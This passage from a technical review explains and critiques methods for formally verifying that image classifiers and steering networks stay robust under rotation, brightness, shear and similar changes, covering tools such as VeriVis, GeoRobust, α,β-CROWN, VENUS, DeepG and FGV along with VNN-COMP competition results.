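We also can't tell from an average how many images passed. Rambo's ten images had 78,185 rotation violations in total, all of which could have come from one image, with the other nine proven safe. The ten images also had 897 brightness violations, and each image can have only about 200, so at least five must have failed. Pei and colleagues do not report how many steering images passed any of the properties.

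The violations often follow no simple pattern. On one photograph, MobileNet, a small ImageNet classifier, failed at every blur size above a threshold, but its failures under changing brightness were scattered across the range, so testing only the darkest and brightest versions would not be enough. The number of violations also grows faster than the range. For one of the DAVE-2 networks, widening the rotation range by half, from ±2° to ±3°, raised the average number of violations from 1,360.5 to 3,573.1.

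Pei and colleagues also report that VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many brightness violations as a gradient-based search, which adjusts the image in the direction that makes the network's output worse. This ratio overstates VeriVis's advantage, because one violation is enough to disprove invariance. A more useful comparison would count the images on which VeriVis found a violation and the gradient search found none.

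They then retrained VGG-16, another classifier, on violating images and tested it on photographs they had not used to make those images. The number of violations fell by up to 60 per cent, but the network still fails the property because some violations remain.

### Where the figure of 31.7 per cent comes from

Pei and colleagues state in their abstract that VeriVis verified its properties for 31.7 per cent of the test images on average. This figure is the mean of four results for MobileNet on 100,000 ImageNet test images: 28.5 per cent for median blur, 34.6 for erosion, 31.0 for dilation and 32.8 for mirroring. Checking each of these properties takes only three or four runs per image. The average does not include any results for rotation, brightness or steering.

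It is also not a certified share, because it can include images that MobileNet labels wrongly. MobileNet's ordinary accuracy on these images was 70.7 per cent. Its label changed for more than half of the images under at most four variations, though some were severe, such as turning the picture upside down.

### The cost of combining changes

VeriVis takes about four minutes per image to check rotation for Rambo, and 31 minutes to check shear for VGG-19, a larger classifier. At 30 frames per second, checking rotation for one second of driving video would take about two hours. Pei and colleagues had already sped up the checks by sending images to the network in batches, which cut Rambo's running time from 33.6 to 0.17 milliseconds per image. At that speed, running Rambo on all 106,722 rotations should take 18 seconds, so most of the reported 242 seconds probably went on other work, such as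 producing the rotated images.

Combined changes take much longer to check, because VeriVis has to test every pairing of their critical values. Rotation and brightness together give 106,722 × 200 cases for Rambo, or about 21 million. At the reported rate, this takes more than 13 hours for a single frame. Adding a shift multiplies the number of cases by another 400.

Real cameras combine changes, and proofs for each change alone do not cover the combinations. Pei and colleagues tested combinations of blur, brightness and shift on MobileNet and found more failures than the product of the separate counts. They conclude that combining changes creates new failures, which is plausible but does not follow from this result. On average, MobileNet fails at 3.7 of 9 blur sizes and 23.2 of 200 brightness levels, and the product of these counts is 86. But if a combination failed exactly when at least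 one of its parts failed alone, about 860 of the 1,800 combinations would fail without combining the changes having created any new failures.

Fog can also be checked this way if the user can describe it with a setting that has a countable number of values. Pei and colleagues laid a fog mask over the image, varied the mask's blur, and found hundreds of violations in MobileNet, Google's image service and one of the DAVE-2 networks. A guarantee from this check covers only that mask and those blur sizes.

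### Does the guarantee survive bilinear interpolation?

Under bilinear interpolation, each pixel is a weighted average of nearby original pixels, so its value changes continuously with the angle. Suppose the corner at (1, 1) in the 3 by 3 image is white, with value 255, and all other pixels are black. The edge pixel at (1, 0) then has the value 255 · sin θ · cos θ. Between 0° and 24.3°, the nearest-pixel image does not change, but this pixel brightens from 0 to about 95, so a single run of the network cannot check every angle in the interval.

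If the software rounds each interpolated value to a whole number, the number of images is still finite, so enumeration remains possible in principle. But every change of one grey level now makes a new image. Rotating a 224 by 224 pixel image by ±2° moves each pixel's source by about 7.8 pixels, adding horizontal and vertical movement. If neighbouring pixels differ by 10 grey levels on average, this gives about 78 changes per pixel and 3.9 million critical angles for a grey-scale image, about 40 times as many as before. These angles depend on the original image's content, so the verifier has to compute a new list for each original. If the network receives the interpolated values without rounding, there are infinitely many images and enumeration cannot prove anything.

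Pei and colleagues used OpenCV, an image-processing library, but do not name the interpolation mode. OpenCV's standard function for rotating images uses bilinear interpolation unless the programmer selects another mode. If they kept the default, VeriVis checked only one image from each interval, so finding no rotation violations for an image does not prove that none exist, although the test was very dense. The same applies to shear and scaling. The violations found are genuine counterexamples whichever mode was used, and the results for brightness, contrast and whole-pixel shifts are unaffected because these changes need no interpolation.

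### GeoRobust: fewer queries and a weaker guarantee

In *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) use bilinear interpolation and try to avoid enumeration altogether. Their tool, GeoRobust, searches for the combination of rotation, shift and scaling that gives the smallest margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class. Like VeriVis, it only queries the network's outputs.

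The method assumes that the margin has a Lipschitz constant K, an upper limit on how fast it can change. Suppose the margin at 5° is 0.5 and K is 3 per degree. Within 0.1° of this angle, the margin cannot fall below 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so the label cannot change there. If K is known, a verifier can cover a whole range of angles with such intervals and prove that the label stays the same throughout.

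GeoRobust does not know K. It uses DIRECT, an optimisation method from 1993 that works without it:

1. GeoRobust treats the ranges of all parameters as one box and queries the network at its centre.
2. It divides the box into thirds along its longest sides and queries the centre of each new box.
3. It selects boxes that could contain the smallest margin for some value of K, which favours large boxes and boxes with a low margin at the centre. It always includes one of the largest boxes, so that no area remains unexplored for ever.
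4. It repeats the division until it reaches a set limit, then estimates a lower bound on the margin.

Wang and colleagues prove that the search approaches the true minimum if it continues long enough. In practice it stops early and calculates its bound as

(lowest margin found) − K̂ · (size of the box around it),

where K̂ is the steepest slope between points it has already queried. If the result is positive, GeoRobust reports the image as verified.

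K̂ can be smaller than K, which can make the bound wrong. Suppose the margin is 1 at almost every angle but drops to −1 and recovers within a window of 0.008 degrees. If no query falls in the window, every observed slope is zero, so GeoRobust calculates a lower bound of 1 and reports the image as verified, although a counterexample exists. The formula also considers only the box around the lowest margin found, but the true minimum may lie in another box. Wang and colleagues state that the bound holds if the chosen box contains the minimum.

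Their convergence theorem guarantees only that, after T iterations with m parameters, the lowest margin found is within K · (T + 1)^(−1/m) of the true minimum. For four parameters and the 150 iterations that Wang and colleagues allow, this is 0.29K. K is measured here across the full width of each parameter's range, so it is at least as large as the change in margin from one end of a range to the other. An uncertainty of 0.29K can therefore easily exceed the margin itself, in which case the theorem does not rule out a negative true minimum.

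GeoRobust is fast, however. For a ResNet50 classifier on ImageNet, with rotations up to 20°, shifts up to 22.4 pixels and scaling up to 10 per cent, it needs about 1,300 queries and 4.5 seconds per image. An evenly spaced grid of 100,000 queries takes 251 seconds, and 46 per cent of images count as robust under both methods. For a network with 300 million parameters, GeoRobust takes about 10 seconds per image. Wang and colleagues tested only classifiers, but the same search could be used to look for the largest change in a steering output.

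On smaller images, too, GeoRobust agrees closely with a grid. For CIFAR-10 photographs rotated by up to 10°, both give 74.8 per cent, with the grid using 2,000 points spaced 0.01° apart. Narrow failures between the points therefore seem rare, but a grid is itself only a sample. With a single parameter, GeoRobust is also little more than a grid. Its settings let it divide the range into thirds at most five times, which gives up to 3⁵ = 243 intervals, and it used 244 queries on average. Over a range of ±10°, this amounts to testing an angle every 0.08° and adding a safety margin based on the observed slopes.

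Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, exclude unsound methods because they want guarantees that are deterministic and sound. They give no further argument, but GeoRobust is one such method. Cohen and colleagues also sample angles and use a Lipschitz constant to cover the gaps between them, but they calculate an upper limit on how fast each pixel can change, whereas the steepest slope in a sample is only a lower limit on the true constant. They then check the network itself with a verifier that works with its weights.

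A sound version of GeoRobust would need a proven upper limit on K for the whole network. Convolutional networks with ReLU have a finite K, but Wang and colleagues note that computing the smallest valid value is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Multiplying the limits of the separate layers gives a simple upper limit. If each of 20 layers can at most double a difference, the product is about a million, and the queries would have to be so close together that the method would no longer be fast.

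## How does a verifier bound a convolutional network's output?

A verifier can use the network's weights when enumeration and queries are not enough. It passes a whole set of images through the network, layer by layer, and computes limits that no output can exceed.

### Convolutions are affine, but ReLU is not

An affine map computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds constants, which is written in matrix form as Ax + b. Bollig defines a layer as an affine map followed by an activation function such as ReLU. A convolution is an affine map because each of its outputs is a weighted sum of a few neighbouring pixels plus a constant. For example, sliding the weights (1, −1) along a row of three pixels gives p₁ − p₂ and p₂ − p₃, so A has the rows (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1).

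A chain of affine maps is also affine. If a steering network had only convolutional layers, its output would change along a straight line as the image brightened, and checking the darkest and brightest versions would be enough to bound it. ReLU(z) = max(0, z) bends this line wherever z passes zero. If z keeps the same sign over the whole set of images, the ReLU is stable. It either copies z or returns zero, and both are affine. If z can take both signs, the ReLU is unstable and the verifier must consider two cases. Thirty unstable ReLUs have up to 2³⁰ combinations of cases, about a billion. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in a neighbourhood, can be handled the same way because max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b.

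Probably no verifier can be both complete and fast in every case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems that encode logical formulas from a class called 3-SAT as ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Some input to the network produces a particular output exactly when the formula can be true. A complete verifier that was always fast could therefore quickly determine whether any 3-SAT formula can be true, and nobody knows a method that does this.

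### Interval propagation

The simplest approach gives every pixel and every intermediate value a lower and an upper limit. If the inputs of a weighted sum lie in intervals with midpoints mⱼ and half-widths rⱼ, the result lies in an interval with

midpoint Σ wⱼmⱼ + b and half-width Σ |wⱼ|rⱼ.

ReLU turns an interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Repeating these two steps through all layers costs about as much as running the network twice. The limits are sound but often loose, as a very small network shows:

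y = x − ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1.

Let y = x − ReLU(x), with x in [−1, 1]. When x is positive, the two terms cancel and y is 0. When x is negative, ReLU(x) is 0 and y equals x, so the true range of y is [−1, 0]. Interval propagation bounds ReLU(x) by [0, 1] and subtracts this from [−1, 1], which gives the wider range [−2, 1]. A value of −2 would require x = −1 and ReLU(x) = 1, but ReLU(−1) is 0.

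The same loss occurs with changes in lighting. If the weights (1, −1) are applied to two pixels whose brightness changes by the same amount ν, the result is (p₁ + ν) − (p₂ + ν) = p₁ − p₂, which does not depend on ν. With ν between −0.1 and 0.1, intervals still allow the result to vary by 0.2 in either direction, because they treat the two pixels as independent.

### Linear bound propagation

CROWN and DeepPoly, two widely used methods, keep track of such dependencies by bounding each value with linear functions instead of constants. Affine layers need no approximation. For an unstable ReLU whose input z lies between l and u, the verifier uses two straight lines:

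αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with a slope α between 0 and 1.

The verifier then works backwards from the output and replaces each ReLU with one of its lines. To get an upper limit on the output, it uses the upper line where the ReLU has a positive weight and the lower line where the weight is negative. This leaves a linear function of the network's input, whose largest value over a box or an interval is easy to compute.

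In the small network, l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper line is (x + 1)/2. Since y contains −ReLU(x), this line gives the lower limit

y ≥ x − (x + 1)/2 = (x − 1)/2 ≥ −1.

The lower line gives y ≤ x − αx = (1 − α)x ≤ 1 − α. With α = 1 the upper limit is 0, and the bounds are exactly the true range. With α = 0 the upper limit is 1, no better than with intervals.

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts methods that fix this slope with the tool α,β-CROWN, which searches for a good one. A real network has one such slope for every unstable ReLU, and the tool adjusts them together by gradient ascent. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a true bound, so stopping the search early makes the bound less precise but keeps it sound.

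No choice of slopes makes the bounds exact for every network. Consider

y = ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(x), again with x between −1 and 1.

The true range is [−0.5, 0], but even the best slopes give a wider range, [−0.75, 0.25], because the verifier relaxes the two ReLUs separately. The property |y| ≤ 0.6 therefore holds, but a verifier using these linear bounds returns "unknown".

### ImageStars

Another way to keep the dependencies is to describe the set of images itself. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, the paper on the latest version of a verifier from Vanderbilt University, define a star as all points

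c + a₁v₁ + … + aₘvₘ, where the coefficients a satisfy Pa ≤ q.

Here c is a centre, the v's are directions, and Pa ≤ q is a list of linear inequalities. If c and the v's are images, the set is called an ImageStar. As long as no pixel reaches its limit, changes in contrast and brightness fit this form exactly, because μp + ν needs only two directions: the image p and an image in which every pixel equals 1.

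An affine layer transforms the centre and each direction and leaves the inequalities unchanged, so the result is exact. For an unstable ReLU, an exact analysis splits the star into one part with z ≥ 0 and another with z ≤ 0, so the number of stars can double at every unstable ReLU. An approximate analysis keeps one star and replaces the ReLU with a new variable that must be at least 0, at least z, and no higher than the upper line from linear bound propagation. For the network x − ReLU(x), this gives the true range [−1, 0] without choosing a slope, but the verifier has to solve a linear program (an optimisation problem with linear constraints) to find it.

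AI2, a tool from 2018, was an early example of this set-based approach. It brought abstract interpretation, a way of analysing ordinary programs on many inputs at once, to neural networks, including convolutional ones. Its sets were zonotopes, which are stars whose coefficients are each limited only by an interval. Several tools still use zonotopes.

An exact method does not always prove more in practice than an approximate one. Tumlin and colleagues ran 20 problems on ACAS Xu, a family of networks, each with 300 ReLUs, that advise aircraft how to turn. Interval propagation in a commercial tool proved none. Exact stars proved 8 and reached the 15-minute limit per problem on 9. Approximate stars proved 10, taking 0.7 seconds per problem on average. On 30 problems with convolutional image classifiers, however, neither intervals nor approximate stars proved any, although both found counterexamples.

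Tumlin and colleagues also offer a probabilistic mode for larger networks. It estimates the output set from samples and can miss some outputs, so a positive result is a statistical guarantee rather than a proof.

### Exact encodings

A verifier can also hand the whole question to a general-purpose solver. In mixed-integer programming, some variables must be whole numbers and all constraints are linear. The equation y = ReLU(z) becomes four inequalities with a switch s that is either 0 or 1:

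y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ us, y ≤ z − l(1 − s).

The inequalities force y = z when s = 1 and y = 0 when s = 0. The solver then minimizes the margin or maximizes the change in steering. If s may also take fractional values, the inequalities describe the same triangle as an approximate star, and tighter values of l and u make this triangle smaller. α,β-CROWN therefore computes bounds by linear propagation first, and calls a mixed-integer solver only for smaller networks.

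Satisfiability solvers treat "the input of this ReLU is positive" as a statement that is either true or false. NeuralSAT, a tool from George Mason University, combines such a solver with bounds on the network. When a set of true-or-false choices makes a counterexample impossible, NeuralSAT records a rule that excludes that set, so it does not examine the same combination again.

The following table compares the methods, assuming a ReLU network and exact arithmetic.

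| Method | Sound | Complete | Range found for x − ReLU(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | yes | no | [−2, 1] |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 | yes | no | [−1, 1] |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | yes | no | [−1, 0] |
| Approximate stars | yes | no | [−1, 0] |
| Exact stars | yes | yes | [−1, 0] |
| Satisfiability or mixed-integer solving | yes | yes | [−1, 0] |

### Branch and bound

Most leading tools combine fast, incomplete bounds with a search over cases. In the standard procedure that Ren and colleagues describe, the verifier keeps a queue of problems, which at first contains only the original one:

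1. It takes a problem from the queue and computes a lower bound on how far the output stays from violating the property.
2. If the bound is positive, this problem is proved.
3. If not, it picks an unstable ReLU and adds two new problems to the queue, one with z ≥ 0 and one with z < 0. The ReLU is affine in both, so the bounds usually improve.
4. When the queue is empty, the original property is proved.

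If every ReLU in a problem has a fixed sign, the network is affine there and a linear program gives an exact answer. The method is therefore complete, though the queue may grow exponentially before the method reaches such problems. Ren and colleagues use the bounds to predict when a single split will not be enough, and then fix several ReLUs at once. This cut the average running time by 17 to 30 per cent on 500 test problems.

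The verifier can also split the input. In the earlier example, y = ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(x), it can divide the range of x at 0. On [−1, 0], both ReLUs return 0, so y = 0. On [0, 1], the second ReLU is stable, and linear bounds place y in [−0.5, 0]. One split is therefore enough to prove |y| ≤ 0.6.

### Why one or two parameters favour splitting the range

For a rotation, the input to split is the angle. Suppose a network has 10,000 unstable ReLUs over a range of 4 degrees. Splitting on 20 of them creates up to about a million problems, each with thousands of ReLUs that may still be unstable. Splitting the range into 1,000 pieces creates only 1,000 problems, each covering 0.004 degrees. Each ReLU's input varies little within such a piece, so most of these inputs keep the same sign. For the rest, the largest gap between the ReLU and its upper line is at most a quarter of the width u − l, which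 shrinks as the pieces get smaller.

The number of cases that can occur is also much smaller than 2^10,000. As the angle moves through its range, the pattern of signs changes only when some ReLU's input crosses zero. If each of the 10,000 inputs crosses zero once, there are at most 10,001 patterns.

This advantage disappears as parameters are added. Cutting each of m ranges into 100 pieces creates 100^m subproblems, which is 10,000 for rotation with brightness and 100 million for four parameters. Pixel noise on an MNIST digit has 784 parameters, one per pixel, so even halving each range would create 2^784 subproblems. Ladner and colleagues report that the verifier PyRAT splits inputs for smaller problems and ReLUs for larger networks.

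To split the range, the verifier also needs sound bounds on the pixels for each piece, which are simple for brightness but take some work for rotation. If the bounds tighten as the pieces shrink, small enough pieces will prove the property whenever the worst change in steering is even slightly below the tolerance. If the worst change equals the tolerance exactly, the splitting may never end.

### What tools could solve in 2025 and 2026

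VNN-COMP runs the competing tools on hardware of equal cost. α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* ranks seven tools, with NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. The 2026 edition ranks thirteen. The runner-up that year was Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. In the main track of 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182.

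Its results on some of the benchmarks (sets of related problems) show how little the size of a network says about the difficulty:

| Benchmark | Networks | Parameters | Varying inputs | Proved | Refuted | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLLVerifyBench | fully connected | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| LinearizeNN | image generator and controller | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 60 |
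| cGAN | image generator and distance estimator | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 21 |
| MetaRoom | convolutional | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | convolutional | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| VGG-16 | convolutional | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| ViT | small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 200 |

The three benchmarks with at most five varying inputs are almost completely solved, although some of their networks are large. This fits the argument for splitting the input, but the comparison is not controlled, because tools had about 15 minutes per problem on LinearizeNN and 100 seconds on CIFAR-100. A better test is SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that uses linear bounds with optimised slopes and never splits. It proved 14 properties on LinearizeNN, where nine other tools reported 59.

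One of those nine was SobolBox, which estimates output ranges from samples and whose developer describes its positive results as unsound. The contest accepts a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, so the scores measure correct answers rather than proofs. The ViT benchmark is especially weak at catching unproven claims, because its designers removed the images for which they could find counterexamples. The tool ACT claimed to have proved all 200 of the benchmark's properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN.

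None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe tests whether a car's steering stays the same when the image rotates or darkens. The closest is LinearizeNN, in which a controller keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centre line using images that a second network generates from the aircraft's position and heading. The output must stay within a band around a linear function of position and heading, so the benchmark tests for a prescribed change, within a tolerance, rather than invariance. Another benchmark has 72 problems that test whether a digit classifier is robust to shearing, and six tools solved them all. A trained network generates the sheared digits, so the proofs cover its approximation of shear, not the geometric formula.

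MetaRoom tests whether classifiers of indoor objects keep the same label while a camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. If the camera's view is 60 degrees wide, such a turn shifts the 56-pixel-wide image by about one four-thousandth of a pixel. The benchmark gives the verifier only the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement. The verifier therefore cannot split the range of the movement, and it has to prove the property for a box of 5,376 independent values even though the movement has a single parameter.

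## How is a range of rotations turned into bounds on pixels?

A verifier that splits a range of angles into pieces has to bound every pixel's value over each piece. Rotation moves the image across the pixel grid, so each pixel's value follows a curve as the angle changes, and the bounds must enclose that curve.

### The rotation and interpolation formulas

Software that rotates an image works backwards. For each pixel of the new image, it finds the point of the original that lands there and reads the brightness at that point. Let the centre of the image be (0, 0) and let neighbouring pixels be one unit apart. If the image turns clockwise by θ, the new pixel at (i, j) takes its value from the point

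u = i cos θ − j sin θ, v = i sin θ + j cos θ.

Cohen and colleagues list similar formulas for other changes. The source is (i − a, j − b) for a shift by (a, b), (i/λ, j/λ) for scaling by λ, and (i − mj, j) for a shear by m.

The source usually lies between pixels, so bilinear interpolation computes

I(u, v) = Σ p(k, l) · max(0, 1 − |u − k|) · max(0, 1 − |v − l|),

where the sum runs over all pixels (k, l) of the original and p(k, l) is their brightness. The weight is zero for any pixel a full unit or more away in either direction. At most four pixels therefore contribute, and inside the image their weights add up to 1.

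Between four neighbouring pixels, I is a constant plus multiples of u, v and uv. Both u and v are curved functions of θ, and their product curves more. When the source point crosses into the next square of the grid, I depends on a different set of four pixels, so its curve can have a kink there.

In the 3 by 3 image with one white corner at (1, 1), rotating by θ gives the edge pixel at (1, 0) the value sin θ · cos θ, or ½ sin 2θ, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). This value rises from 0 at 0° to 0.5 at 45° and falls back to 0 at 90°. Bounds computed only from the two ends of this range would put the pixel at 0 for every angle in between.

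### Why separate limits for each pixel lose too much

In a one-dimensional shift, pixel values change linearly, so the only remaining problem is combining pixels. When a row of black pixels with one white pixel shifts right by κ pixels, with κ between 0 and 1, the white pixel fades to p₀ = 1 − κ and its right-hand neighbour brightens to p₁ = κ. Suppose a network computes the score p₀ + p₁ − 0.9, and the property requires this score to be positive. The true score is 0.1 for every κ.

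Separate intervals let each pixel take any value from 0 to 1. The lowest score they allow is 0 + 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, which would require both pixels to be black, but no shift makes both black at once. Linear bounds express each pixel in terms of κ. Substituting them gives a score of (1 − κ) + κ − 0.9 = 0.1, which proves the property in one step.

Intervals can still succeed if the verifier splits the range. On a piece from a to a + w, p₀ is at least 1 − a − w and p₁ is at least a, so the score is at least 0.1 − w. Ten equal pieces give a lower limit of exactly 0, which is not enough, but eleven prove the property.

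Larger weights in the network increase the number of pieces needed with intervals. If the score is 1,000p₀ + 1,000p₁ − 999, its true value is 1, but intervals give a lower limit of 1 − 1,000w. The verifier then needs more than 1,000 pieces with intervals, but still only one with linear bounds.

### One switch for each setting

The 2018 encoding of Kouvaros and Lomuscio has no curves to enclose, because it leaves out rotation and lets shifts and zooms take only a finite list of settings. Their tool, VENUS, turns the whole question into a mixed-integer program. It gives each setting d a switch δ_d that is 0 or 1 and requires exactly one switch to equal 1. Each transformed pixel is then

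Σ (value of the pixel under setting d) · δ_d.

Shifts of up to one pixel in each direction need nine switches. Contrast and brightness need none, because μp + ν is already linear in μ and ν when p is a fixed number. The encoded network is added next, and the solver searches for a setting at which some other class scores at least as high as the original one. If none exists, the network is invariant over the listed settings.

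Kouvaros and Lomuscio state that this also works for any sequence of these changes. But after the first change the pixels are variables rather than fixed numbers, so a later contrast change multiplies two variables and is no longer linear. Products with a switch can be rewritten as linear inequalities, so the method should still work if contrast comes first.

Shifts by a fraction of a pixel need interpolation. Kouvaros and Lomuscio tried to encode it exactly, but this took too many switches for the solver to handle. They replaced it with an extra layer that lets every pixel vary independently by up to ρ, which is the norm ball again. They recommend setting ρ to the variance of the image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the variance is at most 0.25, but a half-pixel shift across a black-and-white edge changes a pixel by 0.5. The recommended ρ would therefore be too small to cover every interpolated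 image, and raising it to 0.5 would make the ball too large to prove much.

The experiments used a network with 1,481 units and a limit of 200 seconds per digit. For shifts of up to one pixel, VENUS settled only 5 of 100 digits, although nine runs of the network would check the nine whole-pixel shifts in well under a second. For shifts of up to three pixels, it settled 63. It proved none of the digits robust to shifts. Kouvaros and Lomuscio attribute the increase from 5 to 63 to the solver's internal optimisations. A simpler explanation is that a wider range contains more counterexamples, so the solver finds one sooner.

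Some of the other results contradict each other. Subsampling by a factor d replaces each block of d by d pixels with its average. A digit that keeps its label for every factor from 2 to 9 must also keep it for factors 2 and 3. VENUS reported 7 robust digits for factors from 2 to 9 but none for factors from 2 to 3, where it left only 3 undecided. At least 4 of the 7 robustness proofs therefore conflict with the results for the smaller range, unless the two runs used different digits.

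### Writing the change as extra layers

*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) handles continuous parameters by expressing the image change as neural network layers. Its tool, Semantify-NN, places these layers in front of the original network, where they take the parameter as input and output the changed image. An ordinary norm-ball verifier can then check the combined network, whose input may be a single number.

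For brightness and contrast, the extra layers are exact. Each pixel becomes (1 + c)p + b, cut off at 0 and 1, and the cut-off is a difference of two ReLUs:

ReLU((1 + c)p + b) − ReLU((1 + c)p + b − 1).

Changes of hue also fit. Semantify-NN measures hue on a colour wheel numbered from 0 to 6. As the hue h increases from 0, the red component stays full until 1, falls to nothing at 2, stays there until 4 and is full again from 5. This shape is

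1 − ReLU(h − 1) + ReLU(h − 2) + ReLU(h − 4) − ReLU(h − 5).

Green and blue follow the same pattern further round the colour wheel. Mohapatra and colleagues report that Semantify-NN verifies parameter ranges two to three orders of magnitude larger than the same verifiers do using a norm ball in place of the image change. Splitting the input enlarges the ranges by another 100 to 300 per cent.

Rotation is harder because it involves sines, cosines and products, and Semantify-NN has to bound each of these operations separately. In the 3 by 3 example, sin θ lies between 0 and 0.707 for angles from 0° to 45°, and cos θ lies between 0.707 and 1. Multiplying the upper limits gives a bound of 0.707 for the edge pixel, but its true maximum is 0.5, because sin θ and cos θ never reach their largest values at the same angle. Each further operation can widen the bounds again.

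### DeepG: two lines around the whole curve

Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, avoid this build-up by treating rotation, interpolation and any change in contrast or brightness as a single function of the parameters. For each pixel, their tool DeepG finds one line that lies below the function and one that lies above it. They illustrate the lower line with a pixel of a handwritten digit and an angle φ between 0 and π/4 radians (45°):

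1. **Sampling and fitting.** DeepG computes the pixel at five random angles: 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. The values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. A linear program then finds the line that stays below all five with the smallest average gap, which is 1.07 − 0.90φ.
2. **Finding the largest error.** The line may be too high between the samples. At φ = 0 it has the value 1.07, although no pixel can exceed 1. DeepG searches the whole range for the largest amount by which the line exceeds the pixel, and finds 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02.
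3. **Correcting the line.** DeepG lowers the line by 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10. The result, 0.97 − 0.90φ, is a valid lower limit at every angle in the range.

The second step makes the method sound. Let e(φ) be the height of the line above the pixel's curve, and let K be a proven limit on how fast e can change. On any piece of width w,

e(φ) ≤ e(midpoint) + Kw/2.

DeepG repeatedly splits the piece with the highest limit, until the highest limit is within the tolerance of the largest error found so far. It gets K by applying interval arithmetic to the derivative of e, so K can be too large but never too small. This is the main difference from GeoRobust, which estimates K from the slopes in its samples.

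DeepG then passes the lines to the verifier DeepPoly. All the lines use the same angle, so dependencies between pixels can cancel inside the network, as p₀ and p₁ did in the shifted row. The lines don't depend on what the network computes, so a verifier for steering networks could use them unchanged.

Balunović and colleagues prove that with enough samples the result comes arbitrarily close, apart from the search tolerance, to the bounding line with the smallest average gap from the pixel value. A line with a larger average gap could still give a tighter bound on the network's output, because some pixels affect that output more than others.

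### Several lines per pixel

A single lower line and a single upper line fit badly if a pixel brightens and then darkens within one range of angles. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses several lines on each side. At each angle, the lower bound is the highest of the lower lines, and the upper bound is the lowest of the upper lines. The method finds these lines by sampling, fitting and correcting, much as DeepG does.

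Using more than one line tightens the bounds on the edge pixel in the 3 by 3 image, whose value is ½ sin 2θ. Over the range from 0° to 90°, the best single upper line is flat at 0.5 and the best lower line is flat at 0. Using two upper lines, one touching the curve at 22.5° and the other at 67.5°, shrinks the enclosed area by 29 per cent. No number of lines can shrink it by more than 36 per cent, because the region must be convex and therefore include everything between the curve and the straight line joining its ends.

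Batten and colleagues tested two lines per side with a later version of VENUS. They checked 50 MNIST digits for each change, without splitting the range. For rotations of up to 10 degrees, using two lines per side instead of one raised the share of digits verified on a small convolutional network from 20 to 48 per cent. For one range of shears, the share rose from 18 to 50 per cent. The gains were small on a two-layer fully connected network.

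Some of the counterexamples reported for that smaller network may not be real sheared images. Under shearing, VENUS proved 20 per cent of digits and falsified 80 per cent with single lines, compared with 26 and 74 per cent with double lines. If both runs used the same digits, three digits moved from falsified to proved, so their counterexamples cannot have been real sheared images. This probably happened because VENUS searches the whole region between the lines, which also contains images that no shear produces. VENUS is complete for this region but not for the original property, so a program should recompute the sheared image from its parameter before reporting a counterexample.

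Batten and colleagues compared their method with DeepG on MNIST with rotations of up to 30 degrees, dividing the range into ten pieces as DeepG had done. DeepG had verified 87.8 per cent of the digits that the network classified correctly. VENUS verified 90.8 per cent with single lines and 92.9 per cent with double lines. More than half of the improvement therefore came from using a more precise verifier with explicit limits on pixel values, and the rest came from the extra lines. For a combination of rotation and shear on CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures were 54.2, 65.0 and 66.0 per cent, so nearly all of the gain came from the verifier.

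### FGV: many pieces and simple boxes

Batten and colleagues wanted to avoid splitting the range because each piece requires another run of a slow verifier. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, made each run fast enough for splitting to be practical. Their Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV) encloses each pixel's value in a plain interval and propagates these intervals through the network.

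For each small range of angles, FGV computes an interval for the source point (u, v) of every new pixel. It then computes intervals for the interpolation weights of all original pixels. More than 99 per cent of these weights are usually zero, so it stores only the nonzero ones. Finally, it multiplies the stored weights by the brightness of the original pixels and adds the products.

The source points and weights depend on the image size and the angles but not on the pixel values. FGV therefore computes them once and reuses them for every image, as VeriVis does with its list of critical angles. A graphics processor (GPU) performs the same operation on thousands of numbers at once, so it can process all pixels of many images together.

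FGV's bounds are imprecise because it treats the weights as independent, even though they must add up to 1. In the shifted row, if κ lies between 0.4 and 0.5, the two weights lie in [0.5, 0.6] and [0.4, 0.5]. If both neighbouring pixels are white (value 1), FGV bounds their weighted sum between 0.9 and 1.1, although the true value is always 1. The bounds can therefore be loose even where the image is uniform, such as in a patch of sky.

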